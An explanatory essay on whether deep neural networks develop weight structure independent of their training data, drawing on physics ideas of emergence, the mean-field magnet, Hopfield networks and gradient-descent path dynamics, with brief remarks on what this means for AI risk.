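# Can deep neural networks show emergent behaviour that does not come from their training data, and what does it mean for AI risk?

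## What does emergence mean in physics, and why ask about it in neural networks?

A deep neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers by working through examples. Image recognition, machine translation, protein-structure prediction and chatbots all use these networks. Because the examples shape the result so heavily, people usually explain what a trained network does by pointing to its data. They might say, for example, that a chatbot can write French because its training text included French.

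In *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025), the theoretical physicists de Jong, Meigel and Rulands ask whether networks can "exhibit behaviour that does not originate from the training data". They write that emergent behaviour may lead to unpredictable capabilities, which bears on the security of large AI systems. If some of a network's behaviour doesn't come from its training data, developers can't rule out problems by checking the data alone.

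The three physicists find a pattern of strong and weak connections inside small networks, and they say that it arises independently of the data. This is far from demonstrating a dangerous capability. A network can have such a pattern without gaining any new ability, and the ability to carry out a task is also different from how a system behaves when people use it.

The word "emergence" here comes from physics. Machine-learning researchers mostly use it differently, to mean an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack.

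### Networks and how training changes them

The simplest deep networks consist of layers of units called neurons. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer produces the answer. Each neuron in between receives the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each one by a number called the weight of that connection, and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, and passes the result to the next layer.

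A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 1 and 2 through weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 1.1, which the neuron outputs unchanged. With weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the sum is −0.1, and the neuron outputs 0. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

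One network that de Jong and colleagues trained has ten inputs, ten inner layers of ten neurons each, and one output neuron. Each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the network has 1,010 weights. Large language models combine the same basic parts in a more complex arrangement, and the biggest have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a network that should output a number, a common choice is the squared difference between its output and the right answer, averaged over the examples. The procedure called gradient descent works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step against this slope:

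w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a single neuron with one weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 3. Its output is 1 and its loss is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is −8, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the weight rises to 0.58. The output rises to 1.16 and the loss falls to about 3.39. In practice a computer repeats the step thousands of times or more, each time on a small batch of examples. "Training dynamics" means how the weights change over these steps.

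The data enter this procedure only through the loss. The designer chooses the network's layout and the update rule, and a random number generator supplies the starting weights. The randomness is necessary because if all the neurons in a layer started with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would receive the same corrections and stay identical, so the layer could compute no more than a single neuron. In the standard runs of de Jong and colleagues, every starting weight is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. Such a network is close to what they call the homogeneous state, in which all neurons of a layer are equally strongly connected. Their question about emergence then becomes whether the small random departures from this state die out or grow during training.

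### The whole and its parts

Physicists have long asked similar questions about matter. Much of the modern discussion goes back to *More Is Different* (1972), an essay by Anderson, a physicist who worked on solids. Anderson accepted that a few basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but he denied that this lets anyone work out the world from those laws. One of his examples was superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals. Physicists had all the basic laws they needed to explain it thirty years before they did. He argued that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

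His simplest illustration is a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of motion are symmetrical between this pyramid and the same pyramid turned inside out. Over time the molecule is symmetrical too, because the nitrogen slips through the base and back some 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that frequency. Nobody had observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts and so keeps the handedness it started with, although the laws that govern it are just as symmetrical.

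Physicists call this symmetry breaking, meaning that the state of a system has less symmetry than the rules behind it. Anderson's larger examples are crystals, certain magnets and superconductors, in which very many atoms settle into a fixed relation to one another. He later described broken symmetry, in a 1991 article in an American Institute of Physics magazine, as the ability of a large collection of simple objects to abandon its own symmetry.

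Definitions of emergence vary. McKenzie (2025) reviews them across the sciences in *Emergence* and settles on one based on novelty, in which a property of a system of many interacting parts is emergent if the individual parts do not have it. For example, a lump of gold is shiny, although its atoms are not. Mass and electric charge are not emergent, because the mass or charge of the whole is the sum of those of its parts. McKenzie also mentions an alternative that suits neural networks rather well, in which an emergent property is one that a system has in some of its states but lacks when its parts are in random states. A network before training is very nearly in such a random state, so an experimenter can compare it with the same network after training.

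Novelty alone is a loose criterion for emergence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) set a stricter one, which requires a shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour. Coarse-graining produces such a description by replacing many detailed variables with a few aggregate ones. For example, tracking a litre of water molecule by molecule would require a position and a velocity for each of about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules. Fluid dynamics instead uses quantities such as density, pressure and flow, and predicts how the water moves without reference to molecules. Physicists call this an effective theory, meaning one that holds at its own scale and leaves out the system's parts.

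When the large-scale property is a pattern, physicists also look for an order parameter, a single measured quantity that is zero when the pattern is absent and non-zero when it is present. For a magnet, this is the net magnetisation. An order parameter can also settle arguments, because two people who disagree about whether a picture shows a pattern can agree on a number.

When the rules do not favour a particular pattern, one often starts through an instability, in which a uniform state satisfies the equations but small departures from it grow instead of dying out. In *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, Chakraborty (2026) gives a standard case, a layer of fluid between two horizontal plates with the lower plate hotter. If the temperature difference is large enough for buoyancy to overcome viscosity, the resting fluid begins to circulate in a regular pattern. The plate is equally hot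 all along its length, so the spacing of the pattern cannot have come from the heating.

McKenzie makes a related distinction between a crystal, whose atoms space themselves regularly through their own interactions, and an optical lattice, in which a physicist imposes the spacing with lasers. The atoms might look much the same in a photograph, but only the crystal is self-organised. For a trained network, the question is whether the data impose order as the lasers do. McKenzie also warns that what counts as outside a system depends on where an observer draws its boundary, which is to some degree a choice, and this applies to networks too.

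### What physicists dispute

Anderson thought the limit of an infinitely large system was essential to emergence, because only there do transitions between states of matter become mathematically sharp. He wrote that three or four or ten particles whirling around each other do not define the shape of a plate or a football. McKenzie reports that some physicists go further and hold that emergent properties have no definition outside that limit. Taken literally, this would rule out emergence in every real object, including neural networks. In practice, Anderson recognised large-scale behaviour in an atomic nucleus, even though he thought a nucleus only approaches it. Researchers can still draw a useful test from the strict view. A real large-scale pattern should become sharper and longer-lived as the system grows, which they can check on networks of different widths.

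Abruptness is a weaker criterion for emergence. Water's density drops suddenly when it boils, yet the liquid and the vapour do not differ in kind. Raising the pressure and temperature together can take water from one to the other without a jump. So a jump can occur without novelty. McKenzie also lists materials, including glasses, in which novel properties appear through a smooth crossover as the temperature falls. Krakauer and colleagues likewise do not require abrupt change, as long as the shorter description works. A sudden rise in a graph is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence.

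Unpredictability is the most contested of the proposed criteria for emergence. The philosopher Karl Popper and the biologist Ernst Mayr both made it central. The history of physics gives them some support, since theorists who knew the relevant laws failed to predict superconductivity and most other new states of matter before experimenters found them. But theorists did predict some, such as topological insulators, which conduct only at their surface. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield has also shown rigorously for four systems that novel, robust behaviour at a large scale can be deduced from the theory of the parts.

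This dispute matters more to the argument about risk than the other two do. De Jong and colleagues derive their pattern from the rule by which weights change. If the derivation holds, the pattern is emergent in the sense of being novel, but it is also predictable from that rule. Their remark about unpredictable capabilities uses the other sense of "emergent". Getting from emergence to unpredictability requires a further argument, which the physics does not supply.

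Philosophers distinguish between weak and strong emergence. As McKenzie reports David Chalmers's usage, a property is weakly emergent if somebody could in principle deduce it from the parts and their interactions, however hard that may be in practice, and strongly emergent if it can't be deduced even in principle. Physics has no well-established example of strong emergence, and an ordinary neural network is unlikely to be one, because its update rule is completely explicit. Anyone who starts from the same weights and presents the same examples in the same order can repeat the run and get the same network, apart from rounding errors. Emergence in networks is therefore weak, and there is an answer to where a given property came from, even when nobody has found it.

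### A worked example: the mean-field magnet

The mean-field magnet, or Curie–Weiss model, combines most of these ideas and is simple enough to work through on paper. It consists of N spins, tiny magnets that point either up (+1) or down (−1), and every spin interacts equally with every other. The magnetisation m is the average of all the spins, so m is 1 if all point up, −1 if all point down and 0 if they are evenly split. The interaction tends to align the spins, while heat disrupts their alignment. No outside field pushes the spins either way, and the rules are the same for up and down.

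Ma, Sudakow and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of feedback Ising model*, derive the motion of m from the flips of single spins. At temperature T, in units that put the critical temperature at 1, an up spin turns down at the rate ½(1 − tanh(m/T)) and a down spin turns up at the rate ½(1 + tanh(m/T)). The function tanh is S-shaped: it nearly equals its argument when the argument is small, and it levels off at 1 and −1. When the majority points up, then, a down spin is more likely to flip than an up spin. A share (1 + m)/2 of the spins points up and a share (1 − m)/2 points down, and every flip changes the sum of the spins by 2. Adding the gains and subtracting the losses gives

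dm/dt = −m + tanh(m/T)

However many spins there were, one equation for one number remains. It is a small effective theory, and m is its order parameter.

The unmagnetised state m = 0 satisfies the equation at every temperature, because tanh(0) = 0. Its stability is another matter. For small m, tanh(m/T) is close to m/T, and the equation becomes

dm/dt ≈ (1/T − 1) m

Any small magnetisation shrinks when T is above 1, because the bracket is negative, and grows when T is below 1, because the bracket is positive. The rate is −0.5 at T = 2 and 1 at T = 0.5, so at T = 0.5 a small magnetisation multiplies by about 2.7 in each unit of time. That growth slows once tanh begins to level off, and it stops at m ≈ 0.96, where m = tanh(2m). The table shows how m changes in a magnet that starts at m = 0.01, with 50.5% of its spins up and 49.5% down.

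| Time | m at T = 2 | m at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.0037 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.0014 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.0005 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.95 |

The cold magnet ends with about 98% of its spins pointing up, without any outside influence. A slight majority of up spins makes down spins flip more often, which enlarges the majority and makes the remaining down spins flip even more often. If the magnetisation starts at −0.01 instead, it goes through the same values with a minus sign and ends at −0.96. The direction of the final magnetisation therefore depends on chance at the start, while its size depends only on the temperature.

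The model is also relevant to the dispute about abruptness, because its order parameter, the magnetisation, changes continuously even though the cold state differs in kind from the hot one. Just below the critical temperature, T = 1, the final magnetisation is roughly √(3(1/T − 1)). This is about 0.17 at T = 0.99 and falls to zero without a jump as T approaches 1.

We can also picture the motion as a descent. *Affinities and disagreements between Mean-field and short-range critical dynamics* (2021) relates the right-hand side of the equation to the free energy, which falls as the magnet relaxes. In the units used above, the function F(m) = m²/2 − T ln cosh(m/T) satisfies dm/dt = −dF/dm. Above T = 1, F has a single valley at m = 0. Below T = 1, m = 0 is the top of a hump between two valleys, and a magnet that starts near the top slides into one of them.

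Strictly, the equation holds only for infinitely many spins. The magnetization of a finite magnet fluctuates a little, and occasionally it crosses the hump and reverses. Ma and colleagues give the typical time between reversals as e^(CN) for N spins, where C depends on the temperature. *Relaxation time is monotone in temperature in the mean-field Ising model* (2011) traces this kind of exponential growth back to work by Griffiths and colleagues in 1966. At T = 0.5, the height of the hump makes C about 0.33. Apart from a prefactor, that means a reversal about every 26 units of time for ten spins, and one in more than 10¹⁴ units for a hundred. It is doubtful whether the ten-spin magnet's symmetry counts as broken. The hundred-spin magnet is still far from infinite, but its symmetry is broken for any practical purpose, much like that of Anderson's sugar molecule.

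Gradient descent also moves downhill, on the loss instead of the free energy, which is part of why the comparison between magnets and networks is attractive. But the comparison could fail because every training example affects the slope of the loss, while the magnet's free energy depends on the interaction and the temperature and not on any data. To establish their claim, de Jong and colleagues have to show that the homogeneous state of a network is unstable and that departures from it grow into the same kind of pattern whichever examples go into the loss.

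## What would it mean for a behaviour not to come from the training data?

De Jong and colleagues claim that their pattern would appear whatever the training data were. People who say that a behaviour doesn't come from the data often mean something else. They may mean that the data contain no example of it, that nobody could have inferred it from the data, or that nobody intended it. A behaviour can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

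### Four readings of the phrase

A developer can most easily check whether the data contain an example of the behaviour, by searching for one. But the result depends on how specifically the developer describes the behaviour. Suppose a network's training data include thousands of sums but not 17 + 25, and the network answers 42 when a user asks for that sum. The developer would find many examples of addition in the data but none of that exact sum. Most people would say that the network learned to add from its data.

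Suppose that every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could label every photograph correctly from either the animal or the ground. Nobody could tell from the photographs alone whether it would call a cow on a beach a cow or a camel. Information theory limits what any learner can extract from a data set, but this kind of ambiguity is common well within those limits.

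What a person can infer also depends on what else they know. Anyone with the full recipe can repeat a training run and look at the result, so every behaviour is inferable on the broadest version of this reading. On a narrower version, a behaviour is inferable only if someone could predict it without repeating the run. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, suggests that the philosopher Mark Bedau's phrase "underivability except by simulation" may apply to deep networks.

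Some behaviours would appear whatever the training data were. For example, a ReLU network without biases outputs zero whenever all its inputs are zero. Every weighted sum is then zero, and ReLU leaves zero unchanged, so this holds for any weights that training could produce. If the network is trained on house prices, it will predict a price of zero for a house whose features are all zero. Adding that house to the training set, with zero as the correct price, would not change the prediction, so data can contain an example of a behaviour they did not cause.

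A behaviour can be unintended and still come from the training data. For example, a company might train a chatbot on English text and overlook some French pages, and its developers would be surprised when the chatbot used the French it had learned from them. A lack of intention also doesn't remove human responsibility. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, argues that legal analysis should turn from supposed agency in AI systems to human causation, which has become more dispersed and distant.

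| Behaviour | No example in the data | Nobody could infer it from the data alone | Appears whatever the data | Nobody intended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network adds two numbers that never occurred together in training | Yes | No | No | No |
| A network labels a cow on sand as a camel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A network without biases values an all-zero house at nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
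| An English chatbot writes French because of stray French pages | No | No | No | Yes |

De Jong and colleagues claim that behaviour can be independent of the training data, but the studies they cite as earlier signs of this are about abilities that appear suddenly or seem to go beyond the training text. Neither kind of ability shows independence, because a sudden ability may still depend completely on the data, and an ability that goes beyond the text may still need that text.

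### Where else a behaviour can come from

The architecture affects the result, as the network without biases shows, and so do the starting weights and the learning algorithm. Chatbots usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's outputs and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It is clearer to treat these scores, called the reward, as separate from the training data than as part of it, because a developer can change the scoring without changing the text.

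The last ingredient is the situation in which people use the model. If a user invents a word and defines it in the prompt, and the model then uses it correctly in a sentence, the word came from the user, but the model already had the skill of applying a definition. Many systems also select words partly at random, using settings that the operator controls.

A network with two weights can show how the ingredients combine. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its training data is one example in which both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. The behaviour we are interested in is the output for a new case, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. In the standard run, gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and raises them equally until each is 1, so the output for the new case is 1. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

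| Change | Final weights | Output for the new case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Data: the right answer is 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Starting weights: 1 and 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Algorithm: adjusts only w₁ | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| Architecture: no connection from x₁ | w₂ = 2 | 0 |

Every ingredient is a necessary cause of the output 1, in the sense that changing it changes the output. We can't meaningfully say what percentage of that output came from the data, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its length. We can still ask which changes would alter the behaviour, and by how much.

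### Changing one ingredient at a time

The table is a small counterfactual test of origin. The experimenter changes one ingredient, holds the others fixed, trains again and checks whether the behaviour changes. Since training usually involves chance, a single pair of runs proves little. It is better to train many networks on the original data D and many on the altered data D′, and to compare how often the behaviour B occurs:

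Δ = P(B given D′) − P(B given D)

If B occurs in 60 of 100 runs with D and in 58 of 100 with D′, the difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 7. This is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

If changing an ingredient clearly changes the result, the ingredient matters in combination with the others. A result that stays the same is harder to interpret, because it covers only the alternatives that somebody tried. In the two-weight network, gradient descent changes both weights equally as long as both inputs are 1, so the gap between them keeps its starting value whatever the right answer is. Changing the inputs can change the gap. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the right answer is 2, weights that start at zero end at 0.4 and 0.8. An experimenter who varied only the answers would miss this and wrongly conclude that the gap is independent of the data.

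The same problem affects comparisons between real data sets. De Jong and colleagues trained networks on artificial clusters of points, handwritten digits, wine ratings and house prices. A pattern that appears in all four doesn't depend on anything peculiar to wine or handwriting, but it could still depend on something they share, such as inputs that help to predict the answers.

Training on random labels removes that common feature. The experimenter shuffles the answers among the examples so that the inputs no longer predict them, then trains the network as before. A pattern that still appears does not need a learnable relation between inputs and answers. It may still need the particular spread and correlations of the inputs, which the experimenter can remove by replacing the inputs with noise. Even noise has an average and a range, so no experiment removes the data altogether. These tests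 work better for studying structure in the weights than for studying abilities. A chatbot trained on shuffled letters will not write French, but this does not show what role the architecture plays in that ability.

Changing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, gives new starting weights and usually a new order of training examples. If a behaviour appears with some seeds and not others, the data alone do not determine whether it appears. If it appears with every seed, the data, the architecture or both may be responsible, since neither changed. Havlík reports a finding by Summers and Dinneen that a change of about 10⁻¹⁰ in one starting weight can have the same effect as redrawing all of them. Individual networks are therefore extremely sensitive to their starting weights, but their abilities need not be, because two networks with quite different weights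 may both recognise cats.

The most direct way to test whether a network needs examples of a behaviour is to delete the ones that can be found in the training data and train again. Researchers have used this method, called filtering, to study harmful behaviours. If the behaviour persists, the deleted examples were not necessary, although the filter may have missed others or related material may have taken their place. If the behaviour disappears, the cause could be the loss of those particular examples or the smaller data set. Researchers can check which by training on another copy of the data with the same number of random examples deleted. Even when a document is enough to teach a behaviour, deleting it has no effect if another document that remains is also enough.

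### Influence functions

Retraining a large model once for each document would be far too expensive. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Let θ stand for all the trained weights and f(θ) for a number that measures the behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer. The influence of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) lists the slopes of the loss on z with respect to each weight, and ∇f(θ) lists the slopes of the measured behaviour f. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. The formula gives the rate at which f would change if z counted slightly more in training and the weights then settled at the new minimum. Each of the n training examples has weight 1/n in the average loss, so deleting z changes f by about −I(z)/n.

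For example, take a model with a single weight that fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with half the squared difference as its loss. The best weight is their average, 3. H is 1, and the slope of the loss for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. If the measured behaviour is the weight itself, the influence of the 6 is 3, and the formula predicts that deleting it lowers the weight by 0.75. The average of the remaining numbers is 2, so the weight actually falls by 1. The estimate is rough because one example in four is a large share of the data. With a thousand examples the error would be about 0.1%.

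The influences of the four numbers are −2, −1, 0 and 3, which add up to zero. Influences always add up to zero at an exact minimum of the average loss, because the slopes for the individual examples cancel there. Influence functions can therefore show which examples push a behaviour up or down, but not how much of the behaviour comes from the data as a whole. They also keep the architecture and the algorithm fixed.

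Deep networks also rarely meet the formula's assumptions that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. H has about a million entries for a network of only 1,010 weights, so researchers have to approximate it for large models. The result is then an estimate of how the existing network's weights would shift locally, and a new training run without the example might end at quite different weights.

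### Can training "program" something emergent?

An ability could depend on the training data and still be emergent, if emergence only requires that the whole has a property its parts lack. Krakauer and colleagues address this by distinguishing two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex structure arises from simple interactions among simple elements, such as molecules. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system that adapts or learns extracts facts and rules from an environment that is already complex. They put organisms, brains, economies and large language models in the second category.

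Krakauer and colleagues contrast engineered products with a quartz crystal, which produces a voltage when squeezed, a property that was never a target of design, learning or selection. Developers, by contrast, train networks to reach a target. Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can have emergent properties, but they require the shorter description to come from inside the network, not just from its outward behaviour. If extensive training has "programmed" a property, they would hardly call it emergent. A sudden improvement doesn't persuade them otherwise, since an ordinary program may also fail until someone adds the last loop.

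The claim that a language model's abilities are "programmed" needs some support. The model is trained to predict the next word, and nobody gives it arithmetic or translation as a separate target at that stage. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that the training text might amount to a program for these tasks, but they say there is no definitive evidence for this. They also say that the more information about the world the text contains, the weaker the case for emergence becomes, which seems right.

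Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues the opposite, that an ability can depend on training data and still be emergent. He points out that the ability to recognise cats belongs to a network as a whole and not to any neuron or layer. He argues that nobody can deduce such abilities from the behaviour of single neurons, or predict them analytically from the data, because a network may miss some patterns in the data and find others that people haven't noticed. He thinks the architecture, the data, the learning process and the prompt jointly cause these abilities, and that it is a mistake to look for one special cause that makes an ability emergent.

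The two sides disagree more about what "emergent" means than about where abilities come from. Havlík cites a literature survey by Rogers and Luccioni, which found emergence defined both as a property that a model shows without explicit training for it and as a property that it learned from its training data, so calling an ability emergent gives no information about its origin. Havlík's argument also doesn't show that an ability is independent of the training data. An ability that nobody can predict from the data may still vanish when the data change. His claim that the step from neurons to the whole network is probably impossible to derive goes further than his evidence, and physicists have derived it for at least one simple network.

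### A memory that nobody stored

Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) described a network that recovers a complete memory from part of it. His example was finding a full journal reference from one author's surname and the year, even with a spelling mistake. Krakauer and colleagues give this kind of memory as one example of knowledge-in emergence.

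In the version that physicists mostly use, the network has N neurons, each in the state +1 or −1, and every pair of neurons has a connection. A pattern is a list of N such values. To store three patterns a, b and c, the designer sets the weight between neurons i and j to

wᵢⱼ = (aᵢaⱼ + bᵢbⱼ + cᵢcⱼ)/N

with no connection from a neuron to itself. This takes the place of training, without gradient descent or random starting weights. To recall a memory, a user puts the neurons in some starting state. One neuron at a time then adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the sum. No such step can raise a quantity called the energy, and the network comes to rest in a stable state. If all goes well, that state is the stored pattern most like the start.

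A Hopfield network can settle into a stable state that was never stored in it. Hopfield stored five random patterns in networks of 30 neurons and started them from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in stored memories and another 5% ended very near one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states that Hopfield described as "of no obvious meaning". Later work found that many unstored stable states do have a meaning, because they are mixtures of the stored patterns.

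The simplest mixture, v, gives each neuron the majority value among the three patterns a, b and c at its position. If the patterns are random, v differs from a only where b and c both differ from a, which happens in a quarter of positions. So v matches a in 3/4 of positions, and likewise b and c. Physicists express the match as the overlap, the share of positions that agree minus the share that disagree, which here is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) treats these overlaps as the order parameters of the network.

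The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows why v is stable. Apart from a correction that is negligible in a large network, the input to neuron i is the sum of the three pattern values at i, each multiplied by the overlap of its pattern with v:

input to neuron i ≈ ½(aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ)

The sign of this sum is the majority value, which the neuron already has, so no neuron flips. In a network of 10,000 neurons, the overlaps differ from 1/2 by about 0.01, far too little to change any sign. Gayrard (2025) proves in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* that such mixtures remain stable as the network grows, provided that the number of stored patterns doesn't grow too fast. Her formula also gives an overlap of 3/8 for the majority of five patterns. The mixtures soon outnumber the memories. Ten stored patterns have 960 mixtures of three, counting those that use a pattern with all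 its signs reversed.

Nobody stored v, so it satisfies the no-example reading. It fails the independence reading, because the stored patterns determine it. Replacing c with a new random pattern changes v in about a quarter of its positions. Deleting c makes the vote a tie wherever a and b differ, and the mixture becomes unstable. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013) explains that mixtures of an even number of patterns are unstable in the standard model. A developer who wanted to remove v would find no copy of it among the stored patterns, but could remove it by deleting c.

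The other two readings depend on the observer. Somebody can infer v from the patterns with pencil and paper only if they know the storage rule. The textbook calls convergence to unstored states undesirable but inevitable. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) finds a use for some of these states as prototypes, each representing many related memories. A designer who wants prototypes may therefore intend a state that another designer regards as an error.

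The architecture is also a necessary cause. In *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield network near and above saturation* (2025), each neuron's state is a vector instead of a single sign. Simulations that started from an equal mixture of three patterns first moved towards the mixture but always ended in one of the stored patterns. The comparison changes more than the architecture, because the stored patterns also consist of vectors. Still, it shows that storing three patterns is not enough to create a stable mixture.

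The state v changes with the patterns, but the statement "the network has a stable state that matches each stored pattern in 3/4 of positions" is true of practically any three random patterns in a large network. The behaviour therefore depends on the data if we describe the exact state, but looks independent of the data if we use the more general description. Even the general statement fails if all three patterns are identical, because their majority is then the stored pattern itself. The claim of de Jong and colleagues is also general. They predict that strongly connected neurons will form channels from input to output, but not which neurons will have strong connections. Anyone testing that claim must therefore measure the channels in a way that does not depend on which neurons form them, and state the range of data over which the result holds.

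## How could training alone create large-scale structure in the weights?

De Jong and colleagues derive their channels from the gradient descent rule and the layout of the network. They first rewrite the network's output to separate the weights from the activation functions. They then replace the weights with one number per neuron and work out how those numbers change when training starts from small random weights. The training data appear explicitly in their first equation but only within a set of growth rates in the last, so their claim of independence from the data depends on their assumptions about those rates.

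### The output as a sum over paths

A path starts at one input, passes through one neuron in each layer and ends at the output. ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero, so for any given input each neuron is either active or inactive. A path is active if all its neurons are. For a network with no biases and a single output neuron that applies no activation function, the output is

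Ŷ = sum over all active paths of (input at the start × product of the weights along the path)

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, with values 1 and 2, two inner neurons and one output. The first inner neuron has incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and an outgoing weight of 2. Its weighted sum is 1.1, so it adds 2.2 to the output. The second has incoming weights of 0.5 and −0.3. Its weighted sum is −0.1, so it is inactive. Of the four paths from input to output, only the two through the first neuron are therefore active. They contribute 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 2 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.2, which also add up to 2.2.

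The formula is exact, but it is more complicated than it looks because the input and the weights together determine which paths are active. *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2014) had used it to compare a network's loss with the energy of a spin glass, a magnet with irregular interactions. De Jong and colleagues also use paths to give the network a direction in space, from input to output. They look for structure along this direction because the order of the layers matters, whereas swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged.

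Small starting weights can make a deep network's output tiny. A network with ten inputs, nine inner layers of ten neurons and one output has ten billion paths from input to output, each with ten weights. If every weight is about 0.01, the product along a path is about 10⁻²⁰. With inputs of about 1, the output is then at most about 10⁻¹⁰, even if every path is active and none cancel. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the weights must grow much larger before the network can produce an output of about 1.

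### Why connected weights grow together

With half the squared error as the loss, one training example with the right answer Y changes a weight w by

Δw = η (Y − Ŷ) × sum over active paths through w of (input × product of the other weights)

Changing w could also switch a neuron on or off, but this affects the slope only if that neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, which almost never happens.

If the right answer in the small network above is 3, the error is 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.01, the incoming weight of 0.5 rises by 0.01 × 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 0.016, where the factor 2 is the same neuron's outgoing weight. The outgoing weight rises by 0.01 × 0.8 × (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.0088, where 0.5 and 0.3 are the incoming weights. A large weight therefore makes the weights connected to it change in larger steps, and as they grow, it changes in larger steps too.

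Two weights influence each other in this way only if some path runs through both. No path runs through two weights in the same layer, or through two weights in adjacent layers that don't meet at a neuron. In the network with ten billion paths, about ten million run through a typical pair of connected weights, but only about one million run through a pair with at least one layer between them. If each layer has N neurons and the weights are of similar size, connected weights therefore influence each other about N times as strongly as distant ones. De Jong and colleagues conclude that interactions between nearest neighbours dominate.

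This holds for single pairs, but there are many more distant weights than near ones. Doubling all the weights in any other layer doubles every step in this layer for a given error, so a distant layer as a whole has as much influence as an adjacent one. In a nearly uniform network, though, a distant layer speeds up all the neurons in this layer about equally, while the directly connected weights differ from neuron to neuron. It is therefore reasonable to focus on the adjacent weights when studying which neurons gain at the expense of others.

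A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also obey a stricter rule. If the training steps are infinitesimally small, the sum of the squares of its incoming weights minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights stays constant throughout training, for any data set and any differentiable loss. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved this for fully connected networks with ReLU and similar activations in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. ("Homogeneous" in the title means that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, and is unrelated to the homogeneous state.)

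The proof takes one line for a single path with weights u and v, input x and error e. The weight u changes at the rate e·x·v and v at the rate e·x·u, so u² and v² both change at the rate 2e·x·u·v and the difference between them stays constant. A neuron that starts with tiny weights on both sides therefore can't acquire strong incoming weights without also acquiring strong outgoing ones. This holds for any training data and is the most secure part of the argument, but it doesn't imply that some neurons will become stronger than others.

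### From weights to neurons

De Jong and colleagues describe a neuron's strength by its nodal connectivity, r, which is its share of all the weight coming into its layer multiplied by its share of all the weight going out, using the absolute values of the weights. A neuron with 30% of the incoming weight and 20% of the outgoing weight has r = 0.06. In the homogeneous state of a layer of N neurons, both shares are 1/N, so r = 1/N². For a layer of ten, ten values of r replace the hundred weights on each side, as in an effective theory.

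A neuron's share rises when its own weights grow faster than the layer's total. De Jong and colleagues insert the path formula for the growth of each weight and then simplify. They assume that the rest of the network contributes equally to every neuron, which follows if each path is equally likely to be active and random differences between paths average out. They replace the sum of a neuron's signed weights with a constant times the sum of their absolute values. They also set both of its shares equal to √r, because in their trained networks the two shares lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The result for neuron j is

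dr_j/dt = c_j r_j (1 − √r_j) − r_j Σ_{i≠j} c_i √r_i

where c_j is the neuron's growth rate and the sum runs over the other neurons in the layer. The first term makes the neuron grow. The second holds it back when the others grow, since the shares in a layer always add up to one.

The homogeneous state is a fixed point of this equation if all the growth rates have the same value, c. In a layer of ten, r is 0.01 and √r is 0.1. The first term is then c × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009c, and the second is 0.01 × 9 × c × 0.1 = 0.009c, so they cancel.

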